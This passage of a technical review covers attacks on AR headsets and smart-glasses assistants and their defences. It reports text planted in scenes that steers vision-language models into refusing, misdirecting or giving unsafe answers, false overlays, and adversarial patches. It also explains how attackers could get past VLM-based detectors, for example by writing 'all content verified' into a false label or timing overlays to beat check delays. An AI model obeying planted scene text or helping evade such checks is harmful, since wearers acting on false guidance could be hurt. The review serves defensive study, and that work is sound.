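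Zhang and colleagues present these results as illustrated examples. They don't report how many times they tried each case or how often it failed, so the success rate is unknown. The examples are still important because they come from a commercial assistant on the device itself, with whatever protections Meta had in place.

The researchers also tested the hazards on a Quest 3 app that sent its images to GPT-4o. The app warned about metal in the microwave, but it missed the phone among the dishes and repeated the advertisement. The researchers suspect the glasses did worse because Meta's Llama models were weaker, and they recommend that developers use the strongest available model.

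Using a more capable model may help with hazards, but Li and colleagues' results give little evidence that it helps against planted text. At 1 m, GPT-4o followed the text slightly more often than Llama 4 Scout. Within the Qwen family, the large models were much more vulnerable than the small ones. A more capable model may be better at both reading a sign and carrying out its instructions. But Claude Sonnet 4 rarely followed the text at any distance, so capable models aren't necessarily vulnerable. Developers need to measure resistance to planted text separately from general ability.

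Software can achieve a similar result without putting words in the scene. In another attack on the Quest 3 app, malicious code waited for the hand gesture that started a question, then sent its own query 1.1 seconds later. The second answer played over the first, so the wearer heard a reply to a question she hadn't asked. Zhang and colleagues also inserted text through virtual overlays, which reach the model if the app sends it a screenshot of the combined real and virtual view.

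### Blurring suspicious text

Li and colleagues' main defence, TaCo-Guard, tries to remove harmful text before the VLM receives the image. A text-recognition program finds the written regions, and a language model scores each one from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to act as a malicious instruction. TaCo-Guard then blurs every region that scores above 0.7.

In the refusal scenario, the defence cut the attack's success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 100% to 3.8%, probably from 26 photographs to one. Against Qwen3-VL-235B, the rates for refusal, navigation and safety fell from 100% to between 11.5% and 15.3%. The defence helped less in some other cases. Claude Sonnet 4 still gave the attacker's answer in 23.0% of safety trials, down from 61.5%, and the rate for biased descriptions from Qwen3-VL-30B stayed at 7.6%.

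A second defence works inside the VLM. It compares the vectors from the original image with those from the image that TaCo-Guard has blurred. If a vector *v* differs unusually strongly from its counterpart *c*, the software moves it towards *c*:

*v*′ = *v* + *g*(*c* − *v*)

The factor *g* lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the size of the difference. At *g* = 0.8, the vector keeps a fifth of the change that the suspicious text caused. The aim is to weaken the text's effect without discarding the whole region.

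Li and colleagues tested this detector only on navigation and with two models. It reduced the success rate from 34.6% to 7.6% for Llama 3.2 11B and from 3.8% to 0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. TaCo-Guard alone achieved the same rates, so there is no evidence yet that adding the detector improves protection. The detector also needs TaCo-Guard's blurred image and access to the model's internals, which most developers don't have for commercial models.

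The main text reports no adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and tries to get around it. Such an attacker might write in a language that the VLM can read but the text-recognition program can't, or could replace the instruction with a plain false tag. TaCo-Guard looks for instructions, so it probably wouldn't blur a tag that falsely says "cooling water". If it did blur such tags, it would also hide the true ones that the worker needs.

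Li and colleagues acknowledge that too much blurring may remove useful information, but they don't measure how much useful text their defence removes. They also don't report how much delay recognising and scoring the text adds. With smart glasses, both steps would probably have to run on the phone or a server, because the scoring model has about seven billion parameters.

### Replacing text or reading it separately

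Blurring misleading text is an effective defense only if it makes the text unreadable. Lu and colleagues compared ways of changing the misleading text in 600 attacked images. With the text unchanged, two VLMs answered 57.1% of the questions correctly on average. Changes that left the meaning intact, such as moderate blurring, rotation or a different font, raised this to 64.6%. Changing or removing the meaning raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% on clean images.

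The QuISE defence first identifies text in the image that might affect the answer. It then makes two copies of the image, replaces that text with different irrelevant words in each, and asks the model the question again about each copy. If the model gives the same valid answer for both copies, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the answer for the original image.

Suppose the worker asks whether a valve is open, and a sign beside it wrongly reads "closed". If QuISE replaces that word with "violin" in one copy of the image and "Tuesday" in the other, the model has to judge from the handle. If it answers "open" both times, that answer replaces the wrong one.

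Across 8,558 attacked images and four models, QuISE corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors the attacks caused. It made wrong 0.5% to 1.1% of the answers that were correct despite the attack. These figures are better supported than TaCo-Guard's, but the tests mainly used images with misleading answers written into them, not photographs from glasses.

QuISE can't help when the answer has to come from the text. If the worker asks which valve she is looking at, replacing a false "cooling water" tag with two unrelated words will probably produce two different answers. QuISE then returns to the original answer, which is false. The same rule keeps correct labels from being lost, so making it stricter would damage normal use.

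The method is also slower. The VLM has to find the text, select the relevant parts, suggest replacements, and then answer the question up to three times. This takes about six requests instead of one, although some can run at the same time. A worker might accept this delay before closing a valve, but not for every label in view.

Newer models remain vulnerable without added defences. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) optimised images with injected text and reports success rates of 47% against GPT-5.5, 47% against Opus 4.7 and 85% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The most consistent defence used another model to extract all the text from the image and supplied it to the VLM separately. Combined with a change to the prompt, this reduced the rates to 21%, 6% and 5%.

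The attacker in these tests optimised the images only against the undefended models. *Repeat-After-Me* therefore measures whether existing attacks still work after someone adds a defence, not whether an attacker could design new ones to beat it. The images were also digital, so the rates don't predict how often a card on a wall would succeed.

Burbano and colleagues suggest that a system should judge whether an instruction is appropriate for the situation and its task. They argue that it can't solve the problem by ignoring all text or accepting instructions only from approved people, since a self-driving car, for example, has to respond to a stranger holding a sign at roadworks.

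The valve wall is easier to protect than a public road because the plant already has records of its valves and procedures. The app can let the VLM describe the scene but use the plant's records to decide whether a valve may be closed. A card left by an attacker could still make the assistant say something false, but the app wouldn't treat that answer as permission to close the valve.

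## Virtual content that changes the meaning of a real scene

An attacker who controls the valve app can draw "cooling water" over the metal tag on the drain valve. The worker then sees a false label, even though the headset's cameras, tracking and object detector all work correctly.

*Detecting Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality* (Xiu and Gorlatova, 2025) distinguishes three aims for such overlays. An overlay can replace information, as when a mirror-image 3 drawn over the number on an "Exit 3" sign turns it into an 8. It can hide information, such as the 30 on a speed limit sign. It can also leave the real scene fully visible and add false information, such as an arrow pointing left when the emergency room is on the right.

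They define these aims by comparing *R*, the set of facts a person could learn from the real scene, with *A*, the set the same person could learn from the augmented view. After hiding, *A* lacks at least one fact in *R*. After adding, *A* contains all of *R* plus at least one fact that contradicts it. Replacing keeps the number of facts the same but changes at least one.

A detector can't identify attacks just by looking for altered pixels, because useful overlays change scenes too. In one of Xiu and Gorlatova's examples, the attack changes a food warning from "traces of nuts" to "traces of milk". The harmless version puts "nut ingredients" in the same place and font. Both overlays change about the same amount of the image, but the attack could hurt someone with a nut allergy.

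### Whom the overlay deceives

The attacker needs influence over an app or the content it loads. *Is It Real?* gives the example of an analytics library that a developer adds to an app without knowing it contains hidden code. The code reads the positions of surfaces and objects, which the headset already supplies to the app, and draws false content to match them. It doesn't need camera frames, so Apple's restrictions on camera access wouldn't stop it.

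A separate malicious app has less control. It can put its own label near the drain valve, but it normally can't edit a label that the valve app has drawn.

Whether a false overlay is also an attack on computer vision depends on which images the models receive.

| Who or what takes in the overlay | Example at the valve wall | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| The wearer only | The app draws a false label but sends plain camera frames to its VLM | Deception of a person |
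| The wearer and a VLM | The app sends the VLM a screenshot that includes the false label, and both believe it | Deception of both, although the VLM reads the label correctly |
| A VLM, while the wearer ignores it | Small virtual text instructs the assistant to recommend the drain valve | Text injection against the model |
| A model that checks overlays | The overlay's wording makes the checker report that nothing is wrong | Attack on the model, which lets the deception of the wearer continue |

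In the first case, the assistant may even help. If the worker asks which valve she is looking at, a VLM given a plain camera frame can read the metal tag and give an answer that contradicts the label her headset displays.

### Measuring what an overlay covers

ViDDAR, a detector that Xiu (2025), in *Toward Safe, Trustworthy and Realistic Augmented Reality User Experience*, summarises, looks for virtual content that hides something important. A VLM such as GPT-4o first examines the camera image and names the objects that matter, for example a stop sign. An object detector then locates them and a segmentation model traces their outlines. Finally, the software works out how much of each outline lies under virtual content. If *K* is the set of pixels in the object and *V* the set under the overlay, the natural measure is

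|*K* ∩ *V*| / |*K*|

ViDDAR reports an obstruction when virtual content covers more than a fixed share of a real object's pixels. For example, if a valve's tag fills 400 pixels and a virtual arrow covers 300 of them, the covered share is 75%. When it detects an obstruction, a version for the Quest 3 makes the overlay transparent.

On 306 pairs of real and augmented images, ViDDAR achieved an accuracy of up to 92.15%, or about 24 mistakes. The average delay was 533 milliseconds. GPT-4o alone takes several seconds to answer a question about two images, so ViDDAR presumably doesn't wait for the VLM on every frame.

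Measuring how much of the scene virtual content covers can't detect the other kinds of manipulation. The strokes that turn a 3 into an 8 fill the gaps in the digit and hide almost none of it, and an arrow pointing to the wrong valve may hide nothing.

### Comparing the real and augmented views

Xiu and Gorlatova built a second detector, VIM-Sense, to judge meaning. It takes a camera image with and without its overlays. A text-recognition program reads the words in both versions, and the software adds both sets of words to a prompt for a VLM. The VLM then describes the real scene and the virtual content, explains whether one interferes with the other, and answers yes or no on whether the overlay could mislead or harm someone.

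To test it, they made AR-VIM, a set of 452 pairs of short videos from 202 scenes. An attack appears in 241 pairs, and the other 211 contain harmless virtual content. They filmed 307 pairs by pointing a phone at pictures on a monitor, and the other 145 in real surroundings with a Quest 3.

| Method | Accuracy | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| VIM-Sense with GPT-4o | 88.94% | 7.07 s |
| The same without text recognition | 86.95% | 6.96 s |
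| GPT-4o with one short question | 62.83% | 3.35 s |
| VIM-Sense with Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.00% | 5.57 s |
| VIM-Sense with LLaVA-OneVision, an open 7-billion-parameter model | 54.65% | 9.49 s |
| Comparing recognised text only (text attacks only) | 64.02% | 1.05 s |
| Comparing overall image similarity | 53.32% | 0.81 s |

Always answering "attack" would score 53.3%, so the image comparison and the small open model were practically useless. Most of VIM-Sense's advantage comes from the step-by-step questions, and text recognition adds only two percentage points.

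With GPT-4o, the detector missed 26 of the 241 attacks and raised false alarms on 24 of the 211 harmless videos. As with the simulated detectors for place recognition, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. If one overlay in 1,000 were malicious, false alarms would outnumber detected attacks by more than 100 to one.

The prompt's wording also affects the balance between missed attacks and false alarms. When Xiu and Gorlatova removed the standard prompt's remark that the user isn't easy to fool, false alarms rose from 24 to 41. When they instead described the user as easily fooled, the detector caught 228 attacks but also flagged 125 harmless videos. They compared these prompts on the same videos that produced the 88.94%, so that figure may be somewhat higher than the chosen wording would achieve on new scenes.

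### Following each object over time

*A Neurosymbolic Framework for Interpretable Cognitive Attack Detection in Augmented Reality* (Chen, Andreyev and colleagues, 2025) presents CADAR, which compares an object with the same object in earlier frames, so it doesn't need an unaugmented camera image for comparison. CADAR uses GPT-4.1 to turn each video frame into a graph, where objects are nodes and relations such as "the arrow points to the exit" are edges. Each node includes a description, the object's appearance, its importance to the task, and a score from −3 to +3 for how reasonable it is to find the object there.

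The software then matches each object to the same object in earlier frames. It converts the description and appearance into lists of numbers, computes the mean *c* and covariance Σ of the earlier values, and measures how unusual the new values *z* are:

*D*² = (*z* − *c*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *c*)

For a single number, *D*² is the square of its distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. If the number has averaged 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a new value of 0.56 is three standard deviations away and *D*² is 9. CADAR would raise an alarm because 9 is above its limit of 6.63, which normal variation in one number should exceed only 1% of the time. It classifies a jump in the description as a text attack and a jump in appearance as a visual attack.

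CADAR uses simpler rules for the other cases. It reports a removal if an important object is missing for two frames in a row, and an addition if a new object has a low reasonableness score.

GPT-4.1 may describe the same sign differently from one frame to the next, so CADAR uses a particle filter to smooth out the differences. A particle filter normally keeps many guesses about something it can't observe directly, gives more weight to guesses that fit the latest measurement, and draws a new set in proportion to the weights. CADAR uses an object's earlier readings as the guesses. Suppose an exit sign's importance scores so far are 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, and GPT-4.1 then returns 1.0. The reading of 0.9 gets most of the weight, and CADAR stores about 0.89. In a test on 12 videos, accuracy on visual attacks fell from about 81% to 55% as the researchers skipped this step on more frames.

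On 160 attack videos, CADAR reached an overall accuracy of 80.1%, compared with 69.4% for Gemini 2.5, 39.2% for OpenAI's o3, and just over 40% for two video classifiers trained for the task. However, the researchers scored CADAR on each frame and the other methods on each video. An attack may start halfway through a video. If the clean frames count, a detector that never raises an alarm gets half of that video's frames right and still misses the attack. CADAR's 10.7-point lead over Gemini therefore doesn't show that it catches more attacks.

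CADAR also needs a history of clean frames. It detected about 55% of text attacks with three earlier frames for reference and about 80% with 11. A short history also makes the alarm limit unreliable. For a single, normally distributed number, a limit intended to flag 1% of harmless values will flag about 8% if its mean and standard deviation come from five frames.

An attacker inside the valve app could avoid the comparison by showing the false label as soon as the app opens, so that it becomes part of the valve's normal appearance. CADAR could still flag the label as an unreasonable addition, but a name on a valve is reasonable. Chen and colleagues do not report a detection delay, so it is also unclear whether CADAR could keep up with a moving wearer.

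### Overlays that contradict each other

A checker can look for overlays that contradict each other even without a plain camera image or a clean history. Xiu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models under Contradictory Virtual Content Attacks in Augmented Reality*, tested 11 VLMs on this task, using 312 videos they recorded with a Quest 3. Half of the videos contain a contradiction. In one, virtual text says that the restroom is on the right while a virtual arrow points left. In another, a text box warns of a biohazard beside a virtual sign for high voltage.

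Each model received either the middle frame of a video or its first, middle and last frames. The table shows scores from the better setting for seven of the models. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Frames | Accuracy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 88.14% | 19.29 s |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 86.54% | 16.61 s |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 84.62% | 7.26 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 83.97% | 14.29 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 68.59% | 18.01 s |
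| Grok-4 | 1 | 68.27% | 27.76 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3 | 58.97% | 4.29 s |

Extra frames helped some models and harmed others. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 79.81% with one frame to 71.47% with three. GPT-4o scored 56.41% when given only the recognised text, so the task requires vision.

GPT-5's mistakes show why the task is hard. In one video, it failed to recognise a sun icon as virtual, so it missed the contradiction. In another, an arrow led to an out-of-order lift, and GPT-5 assumed the arrow meant another route. It also wrongly flagged a pop-up with a correct notice that a virtual advertisement's offer had expired.

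Some errors may come from the prompt, which asked the models to analyse contradictions, while the scored answer was whether the content could cause misunderstanding, distraction or harm. An overlay can be distracting without contradicting the scene.

In the valve wall example, the benchmark covers the case where a separate malicious app adds a second label while the valve app's correct label stays visible. It's also possible that the valve app is compromised, in which case it can show one false label and nothing that contradicts it. Xiu and colleagues wouldn't count the second case as an attack, because their definition compares virtual items only with one another.

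### Can a model guard the view?

Although these results are encouraging, a VLM can monitor everything the wearer sees only if it receives trustworthy images. ViDDAR and VIM-Sense compare the augmented view with a plain camera image, so an attacker who also alters the camera image defeats them. If "cooling water" appears on the drain valve in both images, VIM-Sense's prompt will describe the text as unchanged.

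An attacker who controls the valve app would also control any checker built into it. The checker would have to run separately and receive both the camera image and the combined view, which on a Vision Pro only approved business apps can do. On a see-through headset, no camera records what reaches the wearer's eyes, so the software would have to calculate how the overlay lines up with the scene from each eye's position. A small error in that calculation could separate the two halves of the false 8.

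Even with good images, the best detectors were wrong in roughly one case in nine. These tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The delays are also far too long for many tasks. When Xiu and Gorlatova ran VIM-Sense with an Android app, in which the user pressed a button to start the check, the average delay over 30 trials was 7.17 seconds. A worker standing at the drain valve can start turning its handle well within that time, and someone following a false arrow at normal walking speed covers about 10 m.

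An attacker can exploit the delay by showing the false label for three seconds and removing it before the check finishes. The headset could hold back every new overlay until the check is done, but then harmless labels would also appear seven seconds late. ViDDAR is fast enough to avoid most of this problem, but only for overlays that cover something.

Attackers can also target the defense itself. VIM-Sense copies the overlay's words into its prompt, so a false label could include a second line saying that the plant has verified all virtual content. The previous section described how often VLMs follow text that an attacker places in a scene. The tests of VIM-Sense and CADAR, and the benchmark of contradictory content, included no such adaptive attacks.

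### Will the wearer notice?

Human raters agreed strongly with the labels in these datasets. Average agreement was 4.53 out of 5 among the 26 people who judged AR-VIM videos and 4.66 among the ten who judged the contradiction videos. But the AR-VIM raters saw the real and augmented versions together and knew that someone had inserted virtual content, whereas a headset wearer sees only the augmented view and is busy with something else.

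In 2023, Cheng and colleagues used mixed reality to manipulate 21 people's sight, hearing or awareness of their surroundings. According to *Is It Real?*, the participants reacted more slowly and tended to blame system malfunctions. The tasks were short and abstract, so they reveal little about how someone following instructions at work would react. *Is It Real?* also cites SwitchAR (2025), which secretly replaced the passthrough video with a 3D reconstruction of the room. None of the 20 participants spontaneously noticed the change.

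The June 2026 experiments in *Is It Real?* used more realistic tasks. The 26 participants believed they were evaluating helpful apps on a Vision Pro. They built a model from blocks, tidied a desk, chose products and walked between the task stations, while each app also carried out an attack.

| Attack | What counted as success | Participants affected | Did they recognise the content as virtual? |
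|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual copies of building blocks | Touching a copy, which started a 10-second advertisement | 26 | 22 mistook at least one copy for a real block |
| Virtual flowers on a waste bin | Giving up because there seemed to be no bin | 22 | 11 said that they recognised the flowers as virtual |
| Logos, patterns and slogans on identical products | A choice or explanation that the overlay influenced | 22 or 23, depending on the product | Many did |
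| Virtual obstacles on a path | Walking around at least one | 23 | 20 of the 23 did |

The headline range of 85% to 100% therefore combines different kinds of success. The 100% counts every touch of a virtual block, including touches by people who were curious or wanted to check whether it was real. Only three people mistook an obstacle for a physical object. The others saw that it was virtual but still walked around it, sometimes because they worried that it might hide something real. Avoiding the obstacle is sensible, but it still gives the attacker control over where someone walks.

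The bin experiment is the most relevant to the valve wall. The 11 people who recognised the flowers as virtual assumed that the whole flowerpot was virtual, so they never looked for a real bin underneath. A similar disguise was less effective on a file tray, where most participants recognised the virtual fruit and worked out what was below, and only seven gave up. A worker who dismisses an obviously fake object in front of the valve might likewise overlook the real valve behind it.

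The shopping result is harder to interpret. The products in each pair were identical, so participants could cite only the overlay or the price when explaining a choice. They also spent no real money. Still, of the 22 people the T-shirt overlay influenced, 19 preferred the shirt with the virtual Nike logo to the one marked "Abibas".

The study had no group without attacks. The researchers argue that it did not need one because nobody detours around an empty floor or overlooks a visible bin. That is reasonable for those two tasks but less convincing for the time added by the advertisements. People who triggered three advertisements took about 31 seconds longer than those who triggered one, but the two extra advertisements together last 20 seconds.

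*Is It Real?* also claims that the most successful attacks were the hardest to detect, but its results only partly support this. Participants rated the product overlays and obstacles as more plausible than the blocks and the bin, yet the only attack with 100% success was the one with the blocks. Virtual content can also seem plausible without being mistaken for a real object, as 20 of the 23 people who avoided an obstacle knew that it was virtual.

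The clearest finding is that no participant's first explanation for the strange events was an attack. Seven people suspected that the advertisements were a bug, and another seven thought the advertisements were part of the experiment. The researchers acknowledge that the cover story may have encouraged such explanations. Even so, a worker whose employer supplies the valve app has similar reasons to assume that a strange label is a fault.

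Participants found touch more reliable than sight for telling virtual objects from real ones. A worker's hand would pass through a virtual valve on a bare wall, but touching a real valve wouldn't reveal that its virtual label was false.

### Delay in a rescue game

People don't necessarily lose trust when a headset responds more slowly, but the evidence is weak. For *CAESAR*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a mixed reality search-and-rescue game that can insert false messages, move virtual hazards away from where they do harm, and delay the display. Their study of 22 people, working in pairs, tested only the display delay.

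Every team played five floors with delays of 0, 17, 62, 9 and 25 milliseconds, in that order. Teams started their first rescue sooner at 62, 9 and 25 milliseconds than with no delay, and rated their trust in the system slightly higher. Trust did not improve significantly at 17 milliseconds. Zhu and colleagues suggest that teams adapted to longer delays by starting rescues earlier. But the improvements all came on the third, fourth and fifth floors, so practice could also explain them. The study can't distinguish adaptation from practice, and it doesn't measure whether anyone would notice a false overlay.

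### Showing where an overlay comes from

The operating system has an advantage over every detector described here because it can identify which app drew each virtual object. A detector that receives only the combined image has to infer each object's source. *Is It Real?* proposes that headsets tag each object with its origin and limit which objects each software library may change. An earlier system, Arya, enforces rules about where virtual content may appear, but these rules don't take the content's meaning into account.

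Permanent marks on all virtual content would spoil many apps, and 18 of the 26 participants preferred reminders that depend on the situation. Another proposal is a mode that hides everything apps have drawn. At the valve wall, the worker could switch to this mode and read the metal tag before touching the handle. This needs no VLM and takes a second or two, but she has to think of doing it, and none of the participants initially suspected an attack. The headset could prompt her at each step that involves closing a valve. The prompt would have to come from the system software, since a compromised valve app could leave it out.

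## Defences for object recognition and what they cost on a headset

An honest app can still draw the wrong label if a patch beside the drain valve fools its detector, and showing which app drew the label doesn't help. Developers can make recognition harder to fool by training the model on attacked images, cleaning each image before the model receives it, or finding and removing the patch. They can also use a certified defence, which comes with a proof that no perturbation of a stated kind can change the output on a given image. None of these methods corrects a tracking error, a planted instruction or a false overlay, which need the defences described earlier.

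### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss on unaltered images. Adversarial training lowers it on the most harmful altered version of each image. If θ stands for the model's parameters, the aim is

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

E is the average over training images *x* with their correct labels *y*. The inner part is an attack such as PGD, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked image. After each adjustment, different changes to the image may be the most harmful, so the software has to repeat the attack in every round of training.

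This makes training take much more computation. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes four models trained with three PGD steps per round. Each step requires a gradient calculation, as does the parameter update, so a round takes about four times the usual computation. The finished model runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same design, which is a big advantage on a headset.

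Adversarial training instead makes recognition less accurate for the wearer. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers, the newest from 2024, with ordinary ones. The table gives averages for three standard image collections with 10, 100 and 1,000 labels.

| Images and limit on the change | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost to adversarial training |
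|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 8/255 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points |

The last column compares each model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. For ImageNet, Bunzel used ordinary models trained with an older method, so a developer choosing today may give up more than 8.52 points. The most robust CIFAR-10 model scored well above the average, with 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under attack, but it chooses among only ten labels.

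These tests used AutoAttack, which combines four attack methods. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) notes that one of them needs no gradients. A model therefore can't score well merely because its gradients are misleading.

These tests allow only tiny changes to each pixel, so the results apply to an attacker who alters the headset's frames, not to one who places printed patterns in the scene.

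Developers can also train a detector on images that contain adversarial patches. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) tested this on YOLOv10 by repeatedly training the detector on patches and then optimising new patches against it. Training made the detector more robust, but the new patches also became more harmful, and the detector recovered only part of its performance against them. Testing only with the patches used in training would not have revealed this remaining weakness.

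Noise in the camera image may add to the damage from adversarial patches. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches reduced the mean average precision of the detector Faster R-CNN from 36.88 to 33.62, and patches with natural noise reduced it to 20.89. The comparison does not include noise alone, so the noise may have caused most of the further drop by itself.

### Cleaning the image before recognition

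A cleaning defence tries to remove the perturbation and leave the picture intact. Recent versions use a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noisy images into clean ones. The software first mixes the frame *x* with random noise *n*:

*x*′ = √*a* · *x* + √(1 − *a*) · *n*

The number *a* lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the frame remains. If *a* is 0.9 and colour values run from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. The largest change that ε = 8/255 allows is 0.063 on this scale, so the noise masks it. The diffusion model then removes the noise in steps, and the classifier receives the result.

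More noise hides larger perturbations but also more of the real image. The diffusion model replaces the hidden parts with plausible detail, which could turn a blurred 3 on a valve's tag into an 8.

According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), later tests found that early figures for accuracy under attack were too high, including the 70.64% reported for the DiffPure method on CIFAR-10.

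*Keep It Real* (2025) shows how much a defence's measured accuracy depends on the attack used to test it. One attack with a perturbation limit of ε = 8/255 left a diffusion-based defence with an accuracy of 69%. An earlier attack by other researchers had cut accuracy to 42.15% with half that limit. *Keep It Real* also reports a more thorough attack on 64 images, which reduced average accuracy to 19.9% after allowing for mistakes the model makes anyway. That attack took two days on two A100 data-centre processors.

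Cleaning is also slow. *NADD* (2026), which proposes another diffusion-based defence, notes that removing the noise can take several hundred steps. If each step took 10 milliseconds on a headset, 300 steps would take three seconds.

### How an attacker works around a defence

The weak attack in *Keep It Real* failed because it didn't get useful gradients through the cleaning step. This problem, called gradient masking, can by itself make a defence look strong even though harmful perturbations still exist.

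If a defence cleans the image with a step that has no usable gradient, an adaptive attacker can estimate one. When the cleaned image is nearly identical to the input, the attacker can run the real cleaning step but calculate the gradient as if the step had changed nothing. This is the simplest form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The estimate is slightly wrong, but it may still be accurate enough to find a perturbation that causes a recognition error.

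Random noise also makes attacks harder because the same image gives a different gradient on each run. The attacker can average the gradients over many runs, much as the designer of a printed patch averages over many views. The tests in *NADD* averaged over 20 runs, which took so much computation that they used only 512 images.

The right test also depends on the defence. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) tests cleaning defences using PGD with averaging, but tests adversarially trained models using AutoAttack. Those models were trained against PGD, so testing them with it would make them look more robust than they are.

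A defence that raises an alarm gives the attacker something else to optimise. If *D* is the alarm's score, the attacker looks for the patch that maximises

*L*(*x* + δ, *y*) − λ*D*(*x* + δ)

This patch has to fool the model and keep the alarm quiet, and λ sets how much the alarm matters.

### Finding the patch and removing it

Like the tracking defence described earlier, a defence for recognition can look for regions with unusually dense texture, and then blank them out. Jedi, an earlier method that *PBCAT* (2025) cites, locates patches by their entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are. In its basic form, if value *k* makes up a share *pₖ* of a region, the entropy is

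*H* = −Σₖ *pₖ* log₂ *pₖ*

A plain grey wall has an entropy of 0 bits, while a region that uses 256 brightness levels equally has 8 bits. An attacker who knows about the entropy check can lower a pattern's entropy by using fewer colours. A pattern with equal amounts of black and white has only 1 bit, however intricate it is. The check may still weaken the attack because it restricts the attacker's design. But a valve's tag can also be dense and colourful, and blanking it out would remove information the detector uses.

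*PatchBlock* (2026) reports running times for a defence against adversarial patches on a laptop and two NVIDIA Jetson boards, which are small computers for robots and similar devices. With the defence, the classifier VGG-19 was about 65% accurate on patched images on both boards. In a person-detection test, the defence took from 0.326 seconds on the laptop to 1.384 seconds on the smaller board.

The paper describes these times as feasible for real-time use. A headset camera running at 30 frames a second would record about 10 frames in the shorter time and 41 in the longer one. The times are for ordinary processors, so a graphics chip might be faster.

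### PatchCleanser's two-mask argument

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) defends against a patch without having to locate it. It covers one part of the image after another with a blank square, called a mask, and compares the classifier's predictions. The masks are large enough and close enough together that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is.

If the patch is at most *p* pixels wide and neighbouring masks start *s* pixels apart, each mask has to be *p* + *s* − 1 pixels wide. For a 32-pixel patch in a 224 × 224-pixel image, masks that are 64 pixels wide and start at most 33 pixels apart are enough. Six positions across and six down make 36 masks.

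Suppose a patch makes a classifier label the drain valve "cooling water". The classifier receives 36 copies of the image, each with a different mask. It outputs "cooling water" for the 35 copies in which at least part of the patch is visible, and "drain" for the one copy in which the mask hides the whole patch.

PatchCleanser checks the minority label before accepting the majority. It takes the copy labelled "drain" and adds each of the other masks in turn. If the answer is "drain" every time, it returns that label. If any answer differs, it rejects "drain" and tests any other minority labels the same way. If none passes, it returns the majority label.

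The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every single mask and every pair of masks. Now an attacker adds a patch:

- At least one mask covers the patch completely. The pixels that remain are the same as in the clean image with that mask, so the answer is correct. The 36 copies therefore can't all agree on a wrong label.
- If a copy has a wrong label, part of the patch must still be visible. One of the second masks covers the patch, which leaves the same pixels as a clean image with two masks. The answer is then correct, so it contradicts the wrong label and PatchCleanser rejects that label.
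- If the first mask already covers the patch, every second mask gives the correct answer. A correct minority label therefore passes. If the correct label has the majority instead, all the minority labels fail and PatchCleanser returns the majority.

The argument holds for any patch pattern, so knowing the defence doesn't help the attacker. The guarantee covers only images that meet the condition, and only patches of the assumed size, shape and number.

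To certify an image, developers test 36 single masks and 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs, or 666 predictions in all. Certification requires the correct label, so they do it in advance on test images. In use, PatchCleanser makes 36 predictions if they all agree, and 71 in the valve example.

If each prediction takes 10 milliseconds on the headset, the first 36 take 360 milliseconds. A new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds, so about 11 arrive in that time. At the same speed, the valve example takes 710 milliseconds.

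In its most accurate setting, the defence that Xiang and colleagues measured took 672.4 milliseconds per image. It labelled 83.8% of clean ImageNet images correctly and certified 62.2% against a square patch covering 2% of the image. Using fewer masks cut the time to 78.8 milliseconds and the certified share to 44.3%.

The 2% limit on patch area can be too small for a headset app. A 20 cm patch fills little of the whole frame from 2 m away, but an app may crop the frame to a valve before classifying it. If the crop shows an area 40 cm square, the patch fills a quarter of it. At that size, Xiang and colleagues could certify only 20.5% of images. Two patches are also harder to defend against than one of the same total area. On 500 images, the certified share was 63.2% for one patch covering 2% of the image and 45.8% for two covering 1% each.

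### Faster successors

*PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) saves time by masking the network's intermediate results instead of the image. The first part of the network runs once, and only the rest runs again for each mask. The method restricts the first part so that each result depends on only a small area of the image, which limits how many results a patch can affect.

The table compares settings on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image. All ran on an RTX A4000, a workstation graphics card.

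| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchCURE, fastest setting | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, masking halfway through the network | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| PatchCleanser, faster setting | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust setting | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |

The fastest setting barely reduces speed, but it lowers accuracy by 5.4 points when there is no attack. It is the most promising certified defence here for a headset, although its speed on a headset's chip is unknown.

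*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) claims higher certified accuracy and less computation. Its method uses one round of masking and covers each possible patch position with several masks. On ImageNet, with a 2% patch, it reports 84.5% accuracy without an attack and 75.5% certified accuracy.

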